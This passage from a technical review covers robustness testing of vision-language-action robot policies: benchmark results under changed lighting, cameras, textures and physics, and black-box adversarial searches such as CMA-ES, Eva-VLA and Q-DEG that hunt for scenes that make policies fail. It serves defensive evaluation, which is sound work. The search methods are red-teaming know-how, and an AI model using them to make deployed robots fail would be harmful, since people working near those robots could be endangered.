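| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| Average drop, ten policies (points) | | 30 | 23 | 62 | 60 |

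Changes in light severely degraded OpenVLA's performance but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 11 points. Camera changes harmed all ten policies more than light changes did, and new starting poses harmed eight of them more than light changes did. Camera changes are probably more harmful because they shift every object in the image, so a policy that has learned to link image position to arm movement sends the gripper to the wrong place. Light changes leave the objects' positions in the image unchanged. New starting poses probably do more harm because they put the arm in states that are absent from the demonstrations, where the recorded movements no longer lead to the object.

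The same policies score somewhat differently on the final benchmark, because its variants are a filtered and rebalanced selection. Under light changes, OpenVLA scores 8.1% instead of 4.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT 88.7% instead of 85.8%. Removing easy variants should lower scores, and all ten policies did score lower under camera changes. But all ten scored higher under light changes, probably because the rebalancing changed the mix of light components. A quoted LIBERO-Plus figure is therefore ambiguous unless the source says which of the two tests it comes from. Neither figure estimates how often a policy will fail at a particular site, where bright overhead light may be common and red light may never occur.

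The average for a factor can also hide large differences between tasks. In the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.3% of the light variants in the Spatial suite but 73.7% in the Object suite.

Texture had the smallest effect of any factor in simulation, but a small experiment with a real robot suggests this may not hold outside simulation. In the cookie-picking task described in the supplement to *LIBERO-Plus*, success fell from 66.7% to 26.7% when the background changed, as large a drop as when the camera moved. No attempt succeeded at the strongest of the three background levels. The experiment did not test lighting, and its ranking of the other factors could easily be due to chance, since every result at a single level is a multiple of 20%, which suggests only about five attempts each.

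### The wrist camera

To find out why changes in lighting did so little harm to some policies, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. When all cameras were blacked out, success fell almost to zero, so the policies were using the images rather than just replaying a movement. When only the third-person camera was blacked out, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their rollouts using the wrist camera. These policies can therefore get much of the information they need from the wrist image when bad light spoils the third-person image. Fei and colleagues argue that the wrist image also changes less under new lighting, because the camera is so close to the object.

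Fei and colleagues ran a more direct test by training OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. Its loss under changed lighting rose from 11 points to 27, so the camera had been preventing somewhat more than half of that loss. The camera made no difference under new textures, where both versions scored about 92%.

Most of the wrist camera's benefit came from long tasks. In the final benchmark, the version without a wrist camera completed 46.0% of the light variants in the Long suite, against 89.4% for the version with one. In the Object suite, the version without it did better, 85.9% to 73.7%. Fei and colleagues trained the version without a wrist camera themselves but used the official weights for the other, so the camera may not account for all of the difference.

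Under changed light, the wrist camera accounts for about 18 of the 81 points between OpenVLA and the full OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA and the one-camera version of OpenVLA-OFT both use a single third-person view, but they scored 4.4% and 68.2%. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the continuous outputs, the action chunks or the fine-tuning.

A policy that relies on the wrist camera is vulnerable to changes in that camera's position, which LIBERO-Plus doesn't test because it moves only the third-person camera. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the robot's hardware, including one that twists the wrist camera's bracket by 1 to 15 degrees and slides it by 2 to 30 millimetres. Averaged over five severities, this change reduced success from 96.6% to 73.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9% to 67.4% for π0.5. Anyone who claims that a policy withstands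 changes in light should therefore state which cameras the robot has, and should include test conditions that darken the wrist image, such as the gripper's shadow.

### Ignored instructions and memorised positions

A policy can also score well under changed light because it uses very little of the information in the scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the Object suite, though it fell considerably on the Long suite. They then changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene. Success fell almost to zero across the policies they tested, and recordings showed the arm carrying out the original task.

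In the Object suite, the scene alone identifies the task, so a network can fit the demonstrations without using the words. The Goal suite uses the same objects for all ten tasks, so the words matter. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 99.0% of the Object variants but only 53.2% of the Goal variants. Averaging over suites would make the model look fairly robust to rewording.

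Tests of object position gave a similar result. Adding distracting objects reduced the performance of five of the policies very little, but moving the target reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had partly memorised where the target stands, the kind of shortcut described in the first section.

The light and texture variants use the same task as in training and, apart from LIBERO's small variations, the same object positions. A policy that reaches for a memorised position can therefore pass them all. A tester can check for this by moving the target, or asking for a different object, under the new light. If the success rate is much lower than on the same modified task under the old light, the policy is less robust to light than its benchmark score suggests.

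### Two changes at once

Real changes often occur together. Low sun, for example, makes hard shadows and can also wash out the image. An evaluator who has tested a policy on only one change at a time might predict its success under two by assuming that each removes a fixed share of the successes, regardless of the other.

Suppose a policy completes 97% of unchanged rollouts, 86% under new light and 77% with sensor noise. The new light preserves 86/97, or 89%, of the successes, and the noise preserves 77/97, or 79%. Independence then predicts a joint success rate of

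$$0.97 \times \frac{0.86}{0.97} \times \frac{0.77}{0.97} = 68\%.$$

If the measured joint rate is 60% (an invented figure), the two changes together do 8 points more harm than predicted.

Fei and colleagues express this as a compositionality gap. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, $s_{11}$ the rate with both, and $S$ the sum of all four. Dividing each rate by $S$ gives its share of the successes in an experiment with equally many rollouts of each kind. The gap is the covariance between the two changes among those successes:

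$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S} = \frac{s_{00}s_{11} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2}.$$

In the example, the gap $\Delta$ is $(0.97 \times 0.60 - 0.86 \times 0.77)/3.20^2 = -0.008$. A negative gap means the changes do more harm together than they would if their effects were independent. The size of $\Delta$ is hard to interpret, so the 8-point shortfall is a clearer way to describe the same result.

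Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success rate when two factors changed together, running 2,000 rollouts for each factor and each pair. Changing only the light gave a success rate of 82.1%. The predictions below assume a success rate of 97.1% with no perturbation.

| Light combined with | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Background texture | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Layout | 60.7% | 57.2% |
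| Sensor noise | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Camera | 48.4% | 39.7% |
| Starting pose | 33.1% | 29.7% |

Every pair of perturbations had a lower success rate than it would if their effects were independent. The largest shortfall was for texture with camera, where the rate was 38% instead of the expected 51%. By the paper's chi-squared test, 12 of the 15 pairs depart significantly from independence. The exceptions are light with texture, light with layout, and light with starting pose. But the test is rather insensitive because it uses only the numbers of successes. If failures are counted as well, all three shortfalls exceed two standard errors, so they are probably real too.

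The paper calls generalisation "intrinsically non-decomposable", which is a broad conclusion to draw from one policy in one simulator. In its tests, predictions from single-factor results were 3 to 13 points too high for pairs of changes, and the error may be no smaller for three or four changes at once. If two conditions are likely to occur together at a site, the tester should run them together.

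### Training on the same kinds of change

Fei and colleagues also tested whether training on varied scenes helps. They replayed the recorded commands from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the replays that succeeded. This works for changes in light and texture because the old commands are still correct. Filtering left more than 20,000 trajectories, which they used to fine-tune the version of OpenVLA-OFT that covers all four suites. Its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

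| Factor | Before | After | In the new training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes, with other settings |
| Texture | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes, with other textures |
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes, from angles 5° away |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes, with other settings |
| Instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes, with other wordings |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects only |
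| Starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

About half of the 11.6-point gain comes from the camera factor. Light and texture together add about half a point, because the policy already handled most of those variants.

The test variations, which Fei and colleagues describe as unseen, are new only in a limited sense, because the new training data contain the same tasks in the same simulator and the same types of change with different values. The new textures are a reasonable test, because a policy can't interpolate from bricks to cobblestones. But a camera angle 5° from one in the training data is a much weaker test, given that the benchmark moves the camera by 15° to 75°. Starting pose is the only factor entirely missing from the new data. The score for changed starting poses rose by 8.6 points to 30.3%, still slightly below the 31.9% of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT models, which are trained on one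 suite each.

Cui and colleagues tested the fine-tuned policy on hardware changes that Fei and colleagues had not designed. It outperformed the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when the third-person camera was turned (86.7% against 70.1%) or moved (78.7% against 59.0%). It did almost no better when the wrist camera or the robot's base was moved, or when the direction of its commands was rotated. The training evidently taught the policy to cope with changes to the third-person camera's position and angle, but not with changed conditions in general.

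Wang and colleagues report a starker result. On their own benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT completed 29.0% of the easiest tasks after training on their data and 0.9% after training on the LIBERO-Plus data. They attribute the difference to the narrow range of movements in LIBERO-Plus, which reuses the original trajectories. That explanation is plausible, but their data also come from the same scene families as their test, and the LIBERO-Plus data don't. The comparison therefore shows that training under varied light and cameras did not teach the policy new tasks, which is a lot to expect of such training.

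### Benchmarks with other designs

Wang and colleagues' LIBERO-X has five levels, and the changes accumulate from one to the next. The first moves objects slightly, the second moves them further, and the third swaps positions and adds irrelevant objects. The fourth changes the objects' colour, texture and size and introduces unfamiliar objects, and the fifth rewords the instruction. The training set has 2,520 demonstrations in which people controlled the robot remotely. Each scene has six tasks on average, so the scene alone no longer identifies the task.

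| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% |
| Average of five policies | 39.4% | 29.6% | 17.0% | 11.5% | 8.2% |

The average success rate is about a third lower at the fourth level than at the third. The fourth level mixes new textures with new objects, so this drop does not measure robustness to texture. At that level, π0.5 completed 28.9% of tasks with confusingly similar objects and 7.2% of those with unfamiliar ones. The scores are also low partly because the time limit is only 1.1 times the average human time, and success rates rose when Wang and colleagues relaxed it. Accumulating changes shows how a policy copes with a difficult scene, but testers can find the cause of a failure by changing one factor at a time. LIBERO-X does not vary the lighting.

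LIBERO-PRO, which another group published in October 2025, focuses on memorisation. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists four of its tests: a new task in a familiar scene, swapped object positions, reworded instructions and restyled objects. The restyled objects fill a gap in LIBERO-Plus, which never changes the surface of the object the robot has to grasp. LIBERO-PRO remains difficult for recent policies. The baseline in *Awomo-SimDataEngine* (2026) scored 46.7%, and adding simulated training data raised the score to 48.0% at best.

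Two other benchmarks are useful mainly because they run in different simulators. COLOSSEUM (2024) varies light, background, camera and layout in RLBench, and VLATest (2025) varies light, camera, layout and language in ManiSkill. If a policy does well under new light in LIBERO-Plus, part of its score may come from how that simulator draws shadows, and a test in a second simulator can reveal this. COLOSSEUM and VLATest both generate their scenes automatically, but according to Fei and colleagues neither breaks a factor down into components, so a poor result under new light wouldn't show whether colour, direction or shadow caused it.

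### Scores in late 2026

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus than the ten in the original study. Comparing their scores requires knowing whether each policy was trained on the benchmark's perturbations. A score is called zero-shot if, after any general pre-training, the policy was trained only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and was first exposed to the perturbations in the test.

The highest clearly zero-shot total among these recent results is 89.6%, from *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026). The policy in *ZimaBlue* (2026) scored 86.7% zero-shot and 5.3 points more after training on LIBERO-Plus data, mainly because its score under camera changes rose from 58.1% to 95.4%. *Libra-VLA* (2026) gained less from such training, rising from 79.5% to 82.3%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for a policy called ABot-M0, or 8,027 successes in 10,030 rollouts.

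Two other high scores are harder to classify. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% after fine-tuning on "the official demonstrations", which could mean those of LIBERO or of LIBERO-Plus. Its 60.9% under camera changes is close to ZimaBlue's zero-shot figure, which suggests that it used LIBERO's. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports the highest total, 93.7%, after 30,000 steps of adaptation to the benchmark tasks. This score is comparable with the zero-shot scores only if the adaptation used ordinary LIBERO data alone.

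| Policy | Total | Trained on LIBERO-Plus perturbations? |
|---|---|---|
| ZERITH V2.5 | 93.7% | Unclear |
| ZimaBlue, with extra training | 92.0% | Yes |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 89.6% | No |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | Unclear, probably not |
| ZimaBlue | 86.7% | No |
| Libra-VLA, with extra training | 82.3% | Yes |
| ABot-M0 | 80.0% | No |
| Libra-VLA | 79.5% | No |

*ZERITH V2.5* also shows that the standard LIBERO score is a poor measure of robustness. Without pre-training on robot data, its policy scored 94.7% on LIBERO and 57.2% on LIBERO-Plus. Between 10,000 steps of pre-training and a full pass through the data, the LIBERO score rose only from 98.3% to 99.0%, while the LIBERO-Plus score rose from 79.2% to 93.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 14-point gain is unlikely to be noise. Pre-training on more varied robot data seems to help at least as much as training on the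 benchmark's own perturbations.

Published scores for a policy of the same name can differ widely. *LoopVLA* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists π0.5 at 65.0% in total and 83.1% under changed lighting, while *ΔWAM* lists it at 85.7% in total and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* measured 96.8% under changed lighting. Different fine-tuning is the most likely explanation, since π0.5 has to learn the LIBERO tasks before anyone can test it on them. *REKI* also found that the published totals of two policies don't match their scores on the individual factors. A buyer comparing two policies should therefore have the same person test both, using the exact weights that will run on the robot.

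Light is now one of the easier factors for most of these policies. The iFLYTEK policy completed 98.4% of the light variants and 94.3% of the texture variants, and *IndustrialVLA-Bench* measured 98.5% under light for Cosmos Policy, which is built on a video model. But in the zero-shot results that Shen and colleagues list, a small policy called VLA-Adapter completed only 71.0% of the light variants, compared with 76.6% of the camera variants, so the success of most policies under changed light doesn't guarantee that a new one will cope. And because the 1,142 light variants come from a fixed sample, even a policy that completes 98% of them might nearly always fail under some lighting condition that a deliberate search would find.

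## Searching for the lighting, texture and object pose that break the policy

Random tests estimate a policy's average failure rate well, but they are a poor way to find a narrow weakness. Suppose a policy nearly always fails when the lamp is in one region that makes up 0.1% of its possible positions. A test with 1,142 random positions, the number of light variants in LIBERO-Plus, has a 32% chance of missing that region. Even if the test hit the region, the resulting failure would probably go unnoticed, because a policy that completes 98% of the other rollouts still fails about 23 of them.

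A search works better when failures lie close together, because it can use each failure to choose where to look next. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the simple task of picking up one of seven objects in a simulator. After each rollout, the program trains a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. It then generates new candidate scenes, sorts them by how much they differ from those already tried, and runs the first one for which the classifier predicts failure. Over 200 scenes, Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 policy failed 65.3% of the time, compared with 35.6% for random scenes. Spreading the scenes out without the classifier gave a failure rate of 36.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the classifier.

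Kanwal and colleagues describe this result as a drop in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but the policy is the same in both tests. The failure rate in a search depends on how good the search is, so it does not estimate how often the robot will fail at work. The experiment also does not involve rare failures, since the policy already fails in more than a third of the random scenes.

This kind of search is called black-box search. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) defines it as search in which the only available information is the score of each point tried, so the effort is measured by the number of points. Black-box search suits robot policies because many simulators provide no usable gradients and a buyer often has no access to the policy's weights.

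### Three kinds of change and one score

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, apply black-box search to object pose, lighting and table texture in LIBERO. They search each kind of change separately and describe it with a few numbers:

- For object pose, three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) turn an object to any orientation, including upside down.
- For lighting, four numbers give the position, radius and intensity of a patch of light.
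- For texture, two numbers give the position of an ordinary image, such as a barcode or a QR code, on the surface of the table.

The light is brightest at its centre $(x, y)$ and fades with distance according to a Gaussian curve. At a point $z$ in the scene, its strength is

$$L(z) = I \exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x,y)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $I$ is the intensity and $\sigma$ the radius. If the radius is 10 centimetres, the light has 61% of its full strength 10 centimetres from the centre, 14% at 20 centimetres and 1% at 30. The formula includes no colour, lamp height or shadows, so it describes a soft spotlight better than it describes low sun through a window.

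Earlier attacks on VLA policies used gradients to compute a coloured pattern, which people could easily spot. Liu and colleagues instead move an unaltered picture around the table. A misplaced delivery label might also cause the failures they find this way.

The search needs a score for each setting. Liu and colleagues use

$$\text{score} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(A^i_{\text{clean}},\, A^i_{\text{adv}}\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}.$$

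Here $A^i_{\text{clean}}$ is the policy's action at step $i$ in the ordinary scene, and $A^i_{\text{adv}}$ is its action in the altered one. The cosine falls from 1 when the two actions point in the same direction to −1 when they are opposite, so the score rises as the actions diverge. The last term adds a large reward $\lambda$ if the robot fails the task.

Measuring only how far the policy's actions deviate would be misleading, because most tasks have many solutions. If a new light makes the arm pass a bottle on the left instead of the right, the actions change a lot but the robot may still succeed. A search that maximised deviation could find only harmless changes like this. Some deviation is necessary when objects are rotated, since a mug whose handle points the other way may need a different grasp. Small deviations can also cause failure, for example when a gripper closes five millimetres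 too far to the side and misses the object.

But failure alone would also be a poor guide, because if the policy succeeds in every setting in a batch, the settings all tie and their scores give the search no direction. The deviation term breaks the tie. Over 300 steps, the sum of cosines lies between −300 and 300, so any $\lambda$ above 600 ranks every failure above every success.

### How the evolution strategy works

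Liu and colleagues maximise the score with the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over settings, which one can picture as a cloud of points that is densest in the middle. It improves the cloud in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of settings from the cloud.
2. Run the policy in each setting and rank the settings by score.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the best-ranked settings, with the most weight on the top one.
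4. Stretch the cloud in the directions in which those settings lay, and narrow it in the others.
5. Enlarge the whole cloud if its centre keeps moving the same way, or shrink it if successive moves cancel out.

For example, suppose the cloud for the light's position is centred 15 centimetres from the edge of the table, and a batch has ten settings. The five most harmful, starting with the worst, are at 32, 28, 35, 20 and 25 centimetres. A simple scheme that Hansen suggests weights them in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, so the centre moves to their weighted average, about 29 centimetres.

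Stretching the cloud helps when two parameters interact. If the light causes failures only when it is both farther left and brighter, the cloud becomes a slanted ellipse, and later batches tend to change both parameters together. The algorithm uses only the ranking of the scores, so in the 300-step example a failure reward of 10,000 has the same effect as one of 1,000.

Liu and colleagues drew 10 settings in each of 50 rounds, or 500 per search. Failure rates rose steeply over the first 20 rounds and levelled off after 40 to 50. This doesn't prove that the search found the worst setting, since the samples may have narrowed around a local peak while other settings in the range may cause more failures. Chance can also make a setting look worse than it is, so a tester should measure the failure rate again on new rollouts after the search ends.

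### What the search found

The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. In the random condition, Liu and colleagues draw the settings uniformly from the range.

| Failure rate | Unchanged | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, light | 23.5% | 38% | 63% |
| OpenVLA, object rotation | 23.5% | 56% | 83% |
| π0.5, light | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| π0.5, object rotation | 4% | 35% | 86% |

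The search found lights that tripled π0.5's failure rate to 12%, which is still low for conditions chosen to be as harmful as possible. Random lights were almost harmless, so a tester who tried only those would conclude that lighting hardly matters. Moving a picture around the table also had a large effect on OpenVLA, which failed 33% of the time with random positions and 71% with optimised ones.

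The random column is an average over settings, so the table shows the difference between typical and bad conditions. It doesn't show how much CMA-ES improves on a simple random search of the same size, which would try 500 random settings and keep the worst.

The worst case found also depends on the range searched. OpenVLA failed 63% of rollouts under the most harmful spotlights that Liu and colleagues found, but 92% of the light variants in LIBERO-Plus, which were not optimised against OpenVLA alone. LIBERO-Plus includes coloured light, hard highlights and missing shadows. The Gaussian spotlight reproduces none of these, so a search over spotlights, with Eva-VLA or a similar method such as FLARE, can't find a weakness to red light.

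### Is the task still solvable?

Rotating an object often changes the correct action, whereas changing the lighting normally does not. A cup lying on its side needs a grip from a different direction, and a policy trained only on upright cups has no example of that grip. Some orientations may make the task impossible. For example, a gripper that has to lift a bowl by its rim may be unable to do so when the bowl is upside down. At most angles, a real object would also topple before the arm reached it.

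Liu and colleagues include all orientations because real objects get knocked over and a narrower range could hide weaknesses. That is a good reason to test a cup on its side, but π0.5's 86% failure rate under rotation combines poor recognition, missing skills and perhaps some impossible tasks. The human-steering check described earlier would identify the poses that are probably impossible. The 12% failure rate under changed lighting is a cleaner measure of robustness to a changed image.

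*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this check. Its search varies 25 parameters at once, including the positions of the objects, camera and lamp, and the colours of the table and reflections. If a sampled scene no longer fits the instruction, an optimisation program repairs it with the smallest possible change. For example, if the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two are far apart, the program moves them closer together.

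The search then runs the policy four times in each scene and gives no credit if all four rollouts fail. Every scene that earns credit is therefore solvable, because the policy has succeeded in it at least once. But the rule also removes many of the solvable scenes where the policy fails most often. If a policy fails 90% of the time in a scene, all four rollouts fail about two times in three, and the search discards the scene. This is sensible for collecting successful rollouts for training. For a safety test, it would be better to use a human operator or a separate planning program to check that each scene is solvable.

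The rule also makes wide parameter ranges wasteful. When Zhao and colleagues drew all 25 parameters uniformly from their full ranges, π0-FAST had no scenes with both successes and failures in 3,200 rollouts, while π0.5 had about 179. π0-FAST failed in nearly every scene, so these tests gave almost no information about where its limits lay.

### How common the found failures are

A policy that fails almost every time at one setting may fail much less often at others. When Liu and colleagues widened an optimised distribution tenfold, the failure rate fell from 98% to 18%, which is also π0.5's failure rate under random rotations in the Spatial suite. The near-certain failures were therefore confined to a small region, and slightly further away the policy did no worse than usual.

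A random test could easily miss the region because, with three angles, it can be very small compared with the space around it. Making a cloud of samples ten times as wide in each direction multiplies its volume by up to 1,000, so few of the new samples land in the original region.

How often such a failure occurs in use depends on the site. If people put cups on a table at random angles, the robot will rarely encounter the bad orientation. But if a chute always delivers bottles at the same angle, and that angle is in the bad region, the robot will fail almost every time. A lamp fixed to the wall can also cause repeated failures if the policy fails under its lighting. The 98% and 18% figures are both useful, but neither predicts how often the robot will fail at a particular site.

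### Retraining on the found cases

Liu and colleagues also used the harmful settings as training data for π0.5:

| Failure rate of π0.5 | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised object rotation | 85.8% | 56.8% |
| Optimised light | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Unchanged scenes | 4% | 5% |

With changed lighting, the failure rate fell almost to its level in unchanged scenes. With rotated objects, the policy still failed more than half the time, as one would expect if some poses need new skills or can't be solved at all. The failure rate in unchanged scenes rose from 4% to 5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

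The meaning of the "after" column depends on whether it comes from a fresh search. If training removed a weakness to a bright spot on the left of the table but created one on the right, rerunning the old settings would show an improvement, while a new search would find the weakness on the right. The main text of *Eva-VLA* does not state whether Liu and colleagues searched again against the retrained policy, so the safest reading is that retraining helped under the kinds of condition that the first search found. The results don't support the claim that the policy's worst-case failure rate under changed lighting is now 6.3%.

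Plain CMA-ES tends to return many versions of a few similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, addresses this by sorting scenes into a grid according to the policy's internal activations at the start of the rollout. A scene earns credit for a higher failure rate than its grid cell has had so far, which steers the search toward new cells. For training, they keep the policy's shortest successful rollout in each hard scene and add 10% of the original demonstrations to limit forgetting. They hold back 20% of the scenes for testing.

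| Success rate of π0.5 | Before | Trained on CMA-ES scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 98.4% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Held-out random scenes | 77.4% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| Held-out CMA-ES scenes | 55.0% | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| Held-out Q-DEG scenes | 38.0% | 70.5% | 81.8% |

Training on Q-DEG scenes raised success by 44 points on other Q-DEG scenes but by only 3 points on scenes that plain CMA-ES had found. A tester who used only Q-DEG would have greatly overestimated the improvement. For another policy, π0-FAST, the same method raised success by about one point on held-out Q-DEG scenes and lowered it by seven points on the ordinary tasks.

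All the held-out scenes come from searches against the original policy, so this experiment doesn't reveal the retrained policy's own weak points either. Finding those requires a new search against the final weights, with at least the same budget and a different random start. Ideally, the tester would also use a second search method.

### Predicting failures from edited images

The searches described so far need a simulated copy of the scene, which can take months to build for a policy that works from camera images. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) starts from real photographs instead. Its method, RoboART, predicts how much a change will harm a policy before anyone tests it on the robot.

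An image generator edits about 100 pictures from the start of ordinary rollouts, following a written instruction to, for example, make the light blue or add a person near the table. A vision-language model compares four versions of each edit and keeps the best, or none if all are poor. The policy then processes the edited pictures, and the program measures how far the policy's internal representation of each picture is from those of the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program marks the picture as an anomaly.

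The program sets the threshold using the policy's normal success rate. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time under ordinary conditions, about 35% of ordinary pictures count as anomalies. The predicted success rate for a new condition is the share of edited pictures that fall below the threshold. If 80 of 100 pictures with blue light are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on two robot policies that grasp objects. Both were diffusion policies, which generate movements from noise much as π0 does, but neither was a VLA policy. The tests covered 12 conditions, including three colours of light and three table colours, with at least 20 real rollouts per policy in each. The predicted ranking of the conditions had a correlation with the measured ranking of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, and the predicted success rates were wrong by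 an average of 10 and 19 percentage points. With so few rollouts, sampling noise alone could produce an average error of up to about 10 points, so it could account for the smaller error but not all of the larger one.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, whereas a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART ranked these two conditions correctly. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions that RoboART predicted would be worst. After further training on these demonstrations, the success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high, and it also rose under other colours of light and table. They did not compare this with training on 300 demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using the predictions.

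The method is particularly weak on lighting because its edits change the colour of the light but not the shadows. It also edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object may look different in each. It uses only the start of a rollout, although a small error can grow later. Unfamiliar images also don't always harm the policy's performance. When Majumdar and colleagues used real pictures of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were still 20 and 21 points, though they had only about 20 pictures per condition.

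Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) extend the prediction to whole rollouts in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They edit the overhead image and use a video model to generate matching views from the other three cameras. The policy outputs its movements, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

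For one Gemini Robotics policy, this method correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce the success rate most, a coloured cloth less, and extra objects on the table least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the experiment included so few kinds of change, and none in lighting. The predicted success rates were also too low, so they are better for deciding what to test first than for estimating how often the robot will fail.

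Full rollouts can reveal failures that a first image can't. In one generated video, the policy reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and it did the same when Choromanski and colleagues recreated the scene with props. But the video model has difficulty simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. A failure in a generated video therefore needs to be confirmed on the robot or in a physics simulator, and a successful rollout in a generated video isn't evidence that the policy is safe.

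The owner of a single robot may not need either method for lighting, since moving a real lamp is easy and gives correct shadows. Edited images are more useful when there are many possible backgrounds and objects, or when a real test would put someone in danger. They don't help with a bottle that is heavier than it looks, since the extra weight doesn't show in a picture.

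## Testing and correcting for physics the camera cannot see

A full bottle, a worn joint and a slow controller can all look normal in every camera image, so a tester has to change them directly and watch how the robot moves. In simulation, this means altering a few numbers. It is harder to choose changes that affect performance, because some large ones don't. In a pilot test reported in *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), objects 20 times heavier and friction at a tenth of its normal value left the policy's success rate in LIBERO unchanged.

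### What a position controller absorbs

Part of the explanation is that LIBERO's movable objects are unnaturally light. They weigh 5 to 136 grams, with a median of 23, so the median object is still under half a kilogram after the change. The rest of the explanation is probably the way the arm works. The policy outputs movements, and a controller turns the gap between the target position and the actual one into force, much as a spring does:

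$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x).$$

A load $W$ pulls the hand down until the spring force balances it, at a distance $W/k$ below the target. Suppose the stiffness $k$ is 1,000 newtons per metre (an invented value). An object of 0.46 kg weighs 4.5 newtons and lowers the hand by 4.5 millimetres. Most tasks tolerate that error, and the policy can partly correct it from the next image. At 100 times its LIBERO mass, the same object has a mass of 2.3 kg and lowers the hand by 23 millimetres, enough to catch the rim of a basket. The success rate of Cosmos Policy fell from 98.8% to 58.0% at 100 times the LIBERO mass, and to 36.8% at 200 times.

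The gripper tolerates a loss of friction in a similar way. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) reports that each jaw in LIBERO pushes with 1 newton for every millimetre it is short of its commanded position, up to 20 newtons. Policies usually command full closure, so an object 4 centimetres wide stops each jaw 2 centimetres short and receives the full 20 newtons from each side. Friction can then hold up $2 \times 20 \times \mu$ newtons, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The median object weighs 0.23 newtons, so a coefficient of 0.006 would be enough to hold it.

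A soft controller with 15% of the stiffness lets the same load lower the hand by 30 millimetres instead of 4.5. But an engineer can't simply make the controller as stiff as possible. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019) warns that badly chosen feedback gains can make a robot unstable and can make it chatter when its commands arrive late.

### Changes that do cause failures

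After the pilot, Zhang, Jin and colleagues chose eleven stronger changes, none of which is visible before the robot moves:

| What changes | Settings |
|---|---|
| Command gain | The controller receives 0.3 or 0.5 times the command, or the factor drops to 0.3 during the rollout |
| Controller stiffness | 15% of normal |
| Delay | Commands arrive six control steps late |
| Offset | 0.1 added to every command, or a random offset of up to 0.1 |
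| Load | 20 newtons pulling the hand down throughout, or 35 while it holds an object |
| Joint strength | One joint at 80% of its commanded torque, or another at 70% |

Five policies averaged only 27.8% success under these changes.

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) model wear inside the joints in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*. π0 completed 91.1% of LIBERO rollouts on a healthy simulated arm, but 74.1% when the joints flexed under load and 68.0% when worn gears had some play. Extra joint friction cut the rate to 36.8%. This friction is strongest near zero speed, so it disrupts small, slow movements most, such as the final approach to an object. The lowest completion rate, 21.1%, came from an error in gravity compensation, the torque the controller applies to hold up the arm's own weight. The ranking of these faults depends on how severe the researchers made each one.

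Hidden changes are also common on real robots. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added a constant bias to the joint positions of real arms doing precise two-armed tasks, and the average success rate fell from 88.8% to 7.5%. They also moved a policy from the workstation where it had learned its task to two others, without calibrating the hardware. Its success rate fell from 95% to 70% on one and 10% on the other.

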